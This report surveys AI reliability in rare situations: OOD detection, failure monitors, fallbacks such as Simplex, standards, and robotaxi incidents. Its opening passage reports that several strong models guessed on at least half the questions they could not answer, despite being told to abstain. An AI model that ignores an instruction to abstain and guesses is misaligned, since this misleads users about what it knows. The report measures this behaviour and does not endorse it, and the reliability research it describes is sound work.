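| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 28 October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 17 November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 17 November | 59% |

Several of the strongest models guessed on at least half of the questions they could not answer correctly, despite the instruction to abstain. The Gemini results show that developers can prevent this even while many tests still reward guessing. The guessing rate also depends on the reasoning setting, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was only 4% with medium reasoning.

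A model can have a low rate even if it answers few questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 8%. The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40. Its rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the 40 questions it abstained on, its rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%, even though it still gets only 10 wrong.

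The size of the penalty for wrong answers affects how leading models compare. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. That implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon, with high reasoning, answers 58% correctly and gets between 4% and 5% wrong. With a 1-point penalty, Fable leads by 67 to 54. With a 9-point penalty, the same answers would give Fable a negative total and Carbon a positive one. Fable might abstain more often if the instructions stated the heavier penalty, but we can't tell from the published scores.

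Tests of this kind are gaining some influence. In its overall index of model intelligence, Artificial Analysis gives a 5% weight to the hallucination rate and 10% to accuracy on the same questions. In HLE-Diamond, another test in the index, models must state their confidence in every answer, but the score depends only on whether the answer is right.

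## Can a system recognise inputs unlike its training data?

A model's stated probabilities are often least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, so developers may add a separate check called an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. It gives each input a numerical familiarity score and flags the input if the score is below a threshold. Many detectors compute their scores from a classifier already trained for another purpose. This saves training a new model, but the detectors can use only what the classifier has learned.

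### Three familiarity scores

Developers rarely have examples of the inputs they want to flag, so they set the threshold with ordinary ones. If they choose a threshold that 95% of ordinary inputs score above, the detector will wrongly flag about 5% of ordinary inputs. They can't know what share of unfamiliar inputs it catches until some turn up.

The simplest score comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). It is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class *c*:

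s(*x*) = max over *c* of *p*(*c* | *x*)

One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to check the highest probability a classifier gives to any class. Researchers call this score the maximum softmax probability, after the softmax function that turns class scores into probabilities. An unfamiliar input should fit no class well, so its highest probability should be low. If a classifier gives an image 40% for cat, 35% for dog and 25% for fox, the maximum softmax probability is 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag the image as unfamiliar.

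Softmax uses only the differences between class scores and discards their overall level. Class scores of 11, 3 and 3 give the first class a probability of 99.9%, and so do scores of 7, −1 and −1. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level. If *f*_c(*x*) is the score for class *c*, the negative energy is

−E(*x*) = log Σ_c e^(*f*_c(*x*))

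The largest class score dominates the sum, so the negative energy is about 11 in the first case and 7 in the second. Training tends to raise the negative energy for inputs like the training examples, so a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary image had a top probability of 1.00 and a negative energy of 11.19, while an unfamiliar image had a similar top probability, 0.99, but a negative energy of only 7.11.

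A third score uses the network's features, the numbers in the layer just before the class scores. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) measures how far an input's features *h*(*x*) are from the average features μ_c of the nearest class:

s(*x*) = −min over *c* of (*h*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − μ_c)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. The formula gives the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance, so familiar inputs score higher. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A difference of 5 from the class average adds 25 to the squared distance on the first feature, where it is very unusual, but only 0.25 on the second.

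### Measuring a detector

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary input has a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Another common measure is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector misses when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ones.

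A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many unfamiliar inputs. Liu, Owens and colleagues tested a small image classifier on six sets of unfamiliar images. The average AUROC was 0.909 with the maximum softmax probability and 0.919 with energy. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the softmax score missed 51% of the unfamiliar images and the energy score missed 33%.

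The test can also be faulty. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector meant to pick out office memos from other documents. The classifier had trained on memos, and the detector's examples of ordinary documents included them, so it correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

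### False alarms when events are rare

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, note that the AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. That frequency strongly affects how useful an alarm is. The "detection error" measure in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) assumes that ordinary and unfamiliar inputs are equally common. If they were, a detector that caught 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary ones would be right in 95% of its alarms.

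Suppose instead that the events make up 1 in 10,000 inputs. Among a million inputs, the same detector would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal inputs | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms, about 0.2%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 normal inputs while still catching 95% of the events. Checking that a threshold achieves this false-alarm rate would take tens of thousands of normal examples.

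Raising an alarm only when two detectors both flag an input would help if their errors were independent. They would catch about 90 of the events and wrongly flag about 2,500 normal inputs, so 3.5% of the alarms would be correct. Two scores from the same network will probably share many errors, which makes the real benefit smaller.

An alarm that is usually wrong is still informative. In this example, it raises the probability of an event from 0.01% to 0.19%. That may justify a minor response, such as taking a second picture, even if it does not justify stopping a machine.

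### Do the scores measure novelty?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these detectors have a more basic fault, which is that they don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Scores based on the classifier's outputs measure its uncertainty about which known class to choose, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an input's features are. An input from a different distribution can have ordinary features and still be classified with confidence.

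Researchers trained a network to distinguish cats, aeroplanes and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested whether a Mahalanobis detector could recognise dogs as unfamiliar. The detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Fur and ears are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network didn't have to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

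A classifier can also be uncertain about familiar inputs. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to train and test classifiers, show several objects, so a classifier may reasonably divide its probability among them. In tests by Li and colleagues, detectors based on the classifier's outputs separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 image models, such detectors missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average at the 95% setting.

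A better formula could fix this only if the features contain the necessary information. Li and colleagues therefore used the features of four networks trained on ImageNet to train an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from both ordinary and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. The oracle still made errors on the harder test sets. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might extract more information from the same features.

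The Mahalanobis detector did worse than the oracle, partly because it also counted differences in irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the researchers needed the unfamiliar images to find those combinations, and the best combinations for one set of images made the detector worse on other sets.

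Balachandran found a similar gap using a different signal, the changes in a network's internal values when parts of it are switched off. In 19 tests across seven datasets, a classifier trained with unfamiliar examples had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector trained without them matched it. The gap was sometimes modest, as in the corrected test on memos, where the classifier scored 0.985 and the best detector trained without unfamiliar examples scored 0.937. Detection can fail as badly as it did in the dog experiment, but that result is not typical.

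### Attempts at repair

Ensembles, which estimate uncertainty from disagreement between models, do not solve this problem. Their members disagree less as they train on more ordinary data, but this does not make unfamiliar inputs less likely to appear. Li and colleagues tested a related method that keeps a range of plausible settings for a network's last layer. It got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training data grew.

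Larger models generally have richer features, which helps. However, even for the largest model Li and colleagues tested, which had trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's AUROC on a difficult test set was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. The best practical detector did worse than the oracle.

Outlier exposure, described in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, changes the training instead. Developers add a large collection of unrelated examples and train the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it receives one. In the tests by Liu, Owens and colleagues, this reduced the average share of missed images from 51% to 8.5%. A version that directly trained the energy score reduced it to 3.3%, with similar accuracy on ordinary images.

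Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the training photographs. In their experiment, it lowered accuracy on ordinary images, and by more than 10% on altered images that the classifier should still have recognised. The two teams used different networks and outliers, which may explain why only Li's team found that accuracy fell on ordinary images.

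The more general difficulty is choosing which outliers to train on. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". The network later put bottles and cans in "other", but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. Training on outliers can prepare a detector for similar inputs, but developers do not know which unexpected inputs it will encounter.

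Another approach is to train a model to estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution, and flag the improbable ones. This differs from estimating how likely an input is to have come from a different distribution. Suppose ordinary values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and unfamiliar values one with a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The detector would flag −3 before 2, because −3 is rarer among ordinary values. But if the two kinds are equally common, −3 is about 3,000 times more likely to be ordinary than unfamiliar, while 2 is about 7 times more likely to be unfamiliar than ordinary.

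### When detection can work

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any algorithm trained only on ordinary data could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's average error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training data grows, for every permitted distribution of unfamiliar inputs.

Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable if every distribution is permitted. The same image might come from either the ordinary or the unfamiliar distribution, and the best decision depends on how often each produces it. An algorithm that has seen only ordinary data has to use the same rule in every case, so it cannot always make the best decision. They also proved that detection can be impossible even when the distributions do not overlap. Detection becomes learnable under extra conditions,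 such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from ordinary ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result by showing that a lack of overlap between ordinary and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that detection can be learned, even with any choice of detector and no fixed limit on the amount of data. They also found simple conditions under which detection works. Suppose developers know that every unfamiliar input is more than some distance τ from every ordinary one. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms will become rarer as the training examples fill in the ordinary region. Detection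 is also possible if there is a limit on how sharply the density of the data can change and the two distributions do not overlap.

These results are compatible with the critique by Li and colleagues. Photographs of cats and dogs differ, but the features of the classifier for cats, aeroplanes and trucks did not separate them. A detector therefore needs features that separate ordinary inputs from unfamiliar ones, and whether a network has them depends on how it was trained.

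In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that the best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs varied with the type of network, its training and the size of the shift. They then predicted which scores would suit a network from eight measurements of how tightly its features cluster by class, without using any unfamiliar data. After learning from one type of network, the method could choose scores for another. Its shortlists reduced the average shortfall from the best available score by 55–80%, compared with always using the strongest single score. The method cannot recover information that the features lack.

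### Predicting failure instead of novelty

Users often care more about whether an answer is wrong than about whether the input is new, so *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) proposes monitoring for wrong answers instead. It defines a model's scope as the inputs the model answers correctly, and a perfect monitor as one that raises an alarm for every input outside this scope and for no others. Such a monitor would ignore a photograph taken in unusual light if the model still recognised the pedestrian in it, but would raise an alarm for an ordinary photograph that the model got wrong.

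Which score works best depends on what it is used to detect. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, tested systems that identify human actions from video and the motion between frames. Maximum softmax probability separated right from wrong answers better than energy did on three of four datasets, and the two were nearly equal on the fourth. At the largest gap, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.873 and energy had 0.801.

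When the combined system answered wrongly, it was also more likely to be less confident than one of its parts working alone. Liu, Dong and colleagues penalised this drop in confidence during training and created artificial failures by swapping some features between the two kinds of input. In their tests, these changes improved the AUROC by up to 1.6 percentage points over the best earlier methods. They did not use outlier exposure, because earlier work had found that it makes right and wrong answers on familiar inputs harder to tell apart.

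New classes are also a problem for failure prediction. A classifier that can only answer "cat", "aeroplane" or "truck" will be wrong about every dog, but a monitor that uses the same features will have trouble telling a dog from a cat.

Robots offer more evidence because a monitor can watch a whole attempt instead of a single image. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, which combines two checks. One tests whether the robot's successive plans are consistent with each other. The other uses a vision-language model, which can process both images and text, to assess from video whether the robot is making progress. The second check can catch a robot that is consistently doing the wrong thing. Sentinel needs a description of the task and recordings of successful attempts, but not of failed ones. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts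 the result of a proposed action, so that the monitor can warn before the robot carries it out.

A system that monitors a robot for failures has to detect them early as well as accurately. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) states the aim as few false alarms on successful attempts and a short average time to detect failed ones. These goals usually conflict, because a failing attempt often looks normal at first.

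*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tests a monitor that reads the internal features of the model controlling a robot, and reports how much its results depend on recorded failures. On 77 failed and 88 successful attempts not used in training, the monitor's AUROC was 0.991. On a physical robot it was 0.84, with an uncertainty range from 0.64 to 1.00. The monitor had at most 14 failures of each physical task to learn from, but the paper attributes the difference mainly to how little of each failure was recorded. Operators stopped the physical robot about two seconds after something went wrong, so only 9–14% of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with 64–66% in a set of simulated attempts that ran to the time limit.

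A system can also look for known failures and novelty together. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) did this for a robot that reads industrial gauges. They trained one model on videos of successful readings and another on known failures, such as a pipe blocking the view. Each model predicts the next frame of a video, and a large prediction error means the video is unlike that model's training data. If both errors exceed their thresholds, the system reports an anomaly.

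The system correctly classified about 91% of the successes, known failures and anomalies when the researchers set its thresholds so that 90% of the calibration videos stayed below them. The share of anomalies it caught fell to 77% when they raised the thresholds to the 95% level, and to zero when they used the highest calibration score. The test included only 53 anomalies, all of kinds the researchers had chosen, such as glare and blur, so the system may do worse on less expected ones.

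### Watching for drift

Ho and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds can become outdated as the surroundings, the operators or the hardware change. A drift monitor looks for such lasting changes by comparing many recent inputs with a reference sample, usually from the training data. The comparison is called a two-sample test, and one common version works as follows:

1. Take 1,000 reference inputs and 1,000 recent ones, and calculate a number for each, such as its familiarity score.
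2. Find the difference between the averages of the two groups.
3. Mix all 2,000 numbers, divide them at random into two new groups of 1,000, and find the difference again.
4. Repeat the third step several thousand times. If fewer than 1% of the random divisions produce a difference as large as the real one, raise an alarm.

The test measures how easily chance alone could explain the difference. Comparing averages would miss a change that raised some scores and lowered others equally, so other versions compare the whole distributions. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A monitor that runs once an hour with a 1% false-alarm rate will raise one about every four days even if nothing has changed.

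Pooling inputs largely avoids the base-rate problem when a change lasts. Suppose a detector flags 5% of ordinary inputs and the system receives 1,000 inputs a day. The detector will flag about 50 a day, give or take about 7, so a monitor that raises an alarm when the daily count passes 70 will rarely raise a false one. If dirt on a camera doubles the rate to 10%, the count will rise to about 100 and the monitor will almost certainly raise an alarm on the first day, but only after the system has processed most of that day's inputs. If the rate rises only to 6%, detection will take about 12 days on average.

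A running total detects small changes in the rate of flagged inputs faster than a daily limit does. Each day the monitor adds the number of flagged inputs minus 55, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. At the ordinary rate the total tends to fall by 5 a day, and at 6% it tends to rise by 5. An alarm set at a total of 30 would detect the increase to 6% in about a week, with fewer false alarms than the daily limit.

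A monitor that compares each week's inputs with the previous week's may miss gradual drift, even if the inputs change completely over a year. Comparing them with a fixed reference avoids this but also produces alarms for harmless changes, such as the arrival of winter. Neither method will detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs looking ordinary, such as the effect of solar panels on electricity demand.

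A single rare event hardly affects these tests. One overturned lorry among a day's 1,000 images would raise the count from about 50 to 51 at most, well within the ordinary variation. The daily comparison would also come too late to help a car avoid the lorry.

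## What should a system do when it meets something it cannot handle?

A warning from a detector is useful only if the system can then do something safer than carrying on. It might withhold its answer, slow down, switch to a simpler controller, stop, or ask a person for help. Engineers call this kind of simpler, safer behaviour a fallback. Each fallback works only under certain conditions and can cause harm outside them.

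### The abstention rule

Suppose a system will fail with probability *p* if it carries on, a failure costs *F*, and a stop costs *S*. Carrying on has an expected cost of *p* × *F*, so the system should stop when

*p* × *F* > *S*, or *p* > *S*/*F*

If stopping loses 5 units of value and failing loses 1,000,000, a system should stop when its chance of failure is above 5 in a million. A system with a 99.99% chance of success should therefore stop, because its 1 in 10,000 chance of failure is 20 times that threshold.

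The rule is simple, but it requires reliable estimates of tiny probabilities. The system would have to distinguish a risk of 2 in a million from one of 10 in a million, often on unfamiliar inputs, where its estimates are least reliable. Such small probabilities are also hard to check against past results.

A milder response changes the thresholds. Suppose slowing down costs 1 and halves the probability of failure. The expected costs are then:

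| Probability of failure | Carry on | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 4 in a million | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 in a million | 10 | 6 | 5 |

The system should carry on below 2 in a million, slow down between 2 and 8, and stop above 8.

The cost of a stop also depends on where it happens. A stop that costs 5 on a quiet side street might cost 5,000 in front of a fire engine, which would raise the basic threshold to 0.5%. A system with one fixed threshold will therefore sometimes stop when it should keep moving.

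### Withholding an answer and slowing down

Abstaining works when somebody else can take over the case in time. A program that reads X-rays can pass a doubtful one to a radiologist. Abstaining is dangerous if nobody looks at the X-ray, or if other software treats a missing answer as a sign that nothing is wrong. If a car's vision system leaves out a shape because it might be only a shadow, the planning software will steer as if the road were clear.

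A moving car needs some other response, because it keeps moving while its software is still selecting an action. Slowing down gives the sensors more time and shortens the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second (72 km/h), but only 10 metres from half that speed. Slowing down helps if the hazard is ahead and the traffic behind can adjust, but a car that suddenly drops to 36 km/h on a motorway endangers the traffic behind it.

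### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Sha (2001), lets a system use a powerful controller that nobody has proved safe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system. A much simpler safe controller can halt the system or carry out basic operations. A monitor selects which controller is in charge. Engineers first used the design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running.

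For a car whose safe controller simply brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the monitor could work as follows:

1. Measure the car's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle.
2. Work out the worst position and speed the car could reach before the next check.
3. If the safe controller could still stop the car in time from there, leave the neural network in charge. Otherwise, switch immediately.

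At 20 metres per second the car needs 40 metres to stop, and it travels another 2 metres between checks if the monitor runs ten times a second. The monitor should therefore switch when a stationary obstacle is about 42 metres away, or slightly further if the network might speed up the car before the next check. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the monitor can switch back once the car is safe and stable.

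*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller only has to maintain or restore safety, so it can be simple enough to verify. It does not have to be able to complete the journey. The monitor switches to this controller whenever the car is about to reach a state from which braking could no longer keep it safe, whatever made the network go wrong. The monitor therefore doesn't have to recognise that a situation is new, which avoids much of the difficulty of detecting unfamiliar inputs.

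This arrangement restricts the high-performance controller. If engineers can prove braking of only 4 metres per second squared because the road might be wet, the monitor has to switch at 52 metres even on a dry road. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for mobile robots. Its system calculates the safe region for current conditions while the robot is running, and can choose between several safe controllers. The system kept the robot safe when the researchers introduced faults and when a controller trained by imitation was in charge.

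The proof of safety also depends on correct measurements. If the vision system misses a pedestrian, the monitor will calculate the distance to the wrong object. A second copy of the vision system would help little, because it would probably miss the same pedestrian. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the design to perception and favours different algorithms or types of sensor, which are less likely to fail together. *GURU* reports that in the nuclear industry's digital control systems, the main concern about common-cause failures is software faults shared by every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

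### Stopping safely

When an automated vehicle cannot complete a trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines this as a state that reduces risk, but does not specify how safe that state must be. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition should include a minimum standard. If a car waiting for remote help pauses in an active traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not, he says, it arguably does not qualify as level 4, the level at which a car must handle its own fallback.

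To pull over, a self-driving car needs working sensors, steering and brakes, and somewhere to stop, but the original problem may have removed any of these. Stopping in the wrong place can also shift risk from the passengers to other people. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that San Francisco's emergency services recorded at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and that the fire department's count later reached 74. These cases delayed crews on their way to emergencies, though nobody definitively showed that they had injured anyone.

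Leaving a bad stopping place can be even more dangerous. In another case that Koopman and Widen describe, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over with the person trapped underneath. The safest action was to stay still, although pulling over is a sensible response to many faults.

### Asking the driver to take over

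Level 3 cars drive themselves but rely on a person as the fallback. ISO calls this person a "fallback-ready user". The user may be doing something else but must be able to take over within a time that suits that activity.

Drivers' takeover times vary widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews an analysis of 520 takeover cases, in which study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 82 metres in 2.72 seconds and almost 600 metres in 19.79. The time depends on the driver's age, the traffic, the urgency and what the driver was doing beforehand. According to the review, there is no agreed takeover time that fits every situation, and times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, where researchers do much of this work.

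Designers need to know about the drivers who are slowest to take over, but most studies report averages, according to research discussed in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026). A fast response may also be a poor one if the driver has not understood the situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study in which some drivers braked but did nothing else to avoid a collision. Other researchers found situations in which drivers could hardly ever regain stable control, and recommended that the car then stop automatically without asking the driver.

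Taking over from an automated system is harder after a long period of inactivity. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the most difficult cases while taking away the practice that would prepare them. She also cited evidence that even motivated people can watch effectively for rare signals for only about half an hour.

A sleeping driver is the extreme case. In the simulator experiment in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the car told participants whether they were allowed to sleep. When they had to drive, it raised their seat, sounded an alarm and gave them 30 seconds before it came to a standstill. At 108 km/h, a car travels 900 metres in that time. It can give that much notice before it leaves a motorway, but not before it reaches a lorry that has just overturned ahead. Asking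 the driver to take over is therefore a reasonable plan for problems the car can foresee, but a poor one for sudden problems.

### When every vehicle asks for help at once

A driverless taxi may request help from a remote operator when it meets a situation it cannot handle. Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles, each of which needs one minute of help every ten hours. Together they need 100 minutes of help per hour, which keeps an average of 1.7 operators busy. If the requests are independent, five operators are enough more than 99% of the time.

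Now suppose that a shared event, such as a power cut that turns off the traffic lights, makes each vehicle ask for help six times an hour. The fleet needs 6,000 minutes of help per hour, or 100 operators working without a break. Five operators can answer only 300 requests an hour. If each vehicle drives for ten minutes between requests and stops while it waits, only about 50 of the 1,000 vehicles will be moving at any time, and each stopped vehicle will wait more than three hours for an operator.

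The company's ordinary records would not show this. If requests were independent, the probability of 100 vehicles needing help at the same moment would be practically zero, but that no longer holds when the requests have a shared cause. Managers therefore have to plan for events that affect many vehicles at once, as well as for the average number of requests.

One stopped car may be a minor nuisance, but hundreds can block each other and the emergency services. An abstention rule that works for each car alone can therefore be wrong for the fleet. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis during a power outage in San Francisco, when Waymo's vehicles sent a surge of requests. Smith warns that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what the shortage of operators alone would cause.

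An event that affects many cars at once can cut off help as well as increase the need for it. Koopman and Widen mention a case in which many cars were stranded, which the company attributed to a concert overloading the mobile phone network, although the concert was not on the street where the cars stopped. Each car therefore needs a fallback that is acceptable even if nobody answers. Operators could also reduce the number of requests by answering a common question, such as whether the traffic lights are off, once and sending the answer to every vehicle in the area.

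Similar surges can happen wherever software refers difficult cases to people. A hospital's classifier might send 1% of scans to a radiologist in an ordinary week, but most scans after a new scanner changes how the images look.

### Restricting where the system operates

Developers can avoid some situations by limiting a system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is approved to operate. For a taxi service, these might include certain mapped streets, a maximum speed, and no snow.

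Restrictions reduce the number of combinations that developers have to prepare for. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent, such as rain, darkness and roadworks, have 1,024 combinations. Excluding three of the conditions leaves 128. Developers can then collect data and experience in the easier conditions and add the others gradually. This gives them more time to prepare, but unfamiliar situations can still occur within the restrictions, such as an overturned lorry blocking an approved street on a clear day.

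Someone or something also has to enforce the system's operating limits. Koopman and Widen point out that a pilot is responsible for keeping an ordinary aircraft out of extreme weather, whereas a driverless car has to keep itself out of such conditions by default. It may have to refuse a trip, and it needs a safe response if conditions change suddenly during one.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles and other products from the US standards organisation UL (2023), requires a developer who excludes a condition to argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk. If a car's operational design domain excludes snow, for example, the developer still has to consider snow that nobody forecast. The developer might argue that the car can stop safely in its lane, and present evidence that such snow is rare enough in that area that the extra risk from these stops is acceptable.

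### What standards and laws require

Traditional car-safety standards focus on faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed. Its examples include an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes, and a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because its specification left it out. The standard explicitly includes machine learning and remote assistance. It also covers restricting a system's functions, handing over control, evaluating unknown scenarios, and monitoring after release.

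Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 assumes developers can write a sufficiently complete specification before release. The standard acknowledges unknown scenarios, but no list of tests can show that developers have thought of everything. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025.

UL 4600 asks for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. The developer has to consider a long list of possible problems and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the vehicle does not have to work normally in every situation. The standard does not decide how much risk society should accept or assess whether people can take over safely. If a car is supposed to give ten seconds' warning, the standard covers whether it gives the full ten seconds, but not whether ten seconds is enough.

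ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts existing car standards to AI. It states that detailed requirements are impossible because the uses of AI vary too much and the technology is changing too fast. Developers must instead build a safety argument for their own project and re-examine it periodically once the system is in use. It also covers collecting data from the road, retraining the model and approving it again. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

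The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 15*). Developers may achieve this through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. *Recital 75* (Mishcon de Reya), an explanatory passage, mentions "unexpected situations" and suggests mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. The Act does not set a probability of failure at which a system must stop.

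The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* also requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime after sale. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the robustness duty, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The regulation did not separately postpone the monitoring duty, but it has little practical effect until the rules defining high-risk systems apply on the same dates. Models of a system already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes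 significantly.

These duties largely do not apply to driverless cars, because motor vehicles belong to Section B of Annex I, a group of products that the Act mostly leaves to their own safety laws. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group. Corresponding requirements for AI are supposed to be added to those safety laws later.

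## What have driverless taxis shown about rare events on public roads?

Waymo runs taxis with no driver in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel, according to the company. Somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles, so the fleet has driven the equivalent of about 450 lifetimes. Events that an ordinary driver meets once in a lifetime are therefore fairly routine for the fleet.

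When a driverless car handles an event badly, the fault may lie in what the car perceived, which action it chose, what it did as a fallback, or how the whole fleet responded. Much of the evidence comes from recall reports that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Each report gives the company's own explanation of the fault. Because Waymo owns the cars, it can carry out these recalls by changing their software or restricting where they drive, without sending them to a garage.

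### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. After each change it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

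When the software finally detected an emergency, it waited one second before responding, a delay that Uber had added to prevent needless braking. The last safeguard was a safety driver, who was looking at a phone. The car's perception, its decision-making and its human backup had all failed in under six seconds. The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's poor safety management.

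### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. Waymo's cars did stop, but in September 2025 some began to drive on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software had long included a feature that moved a car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

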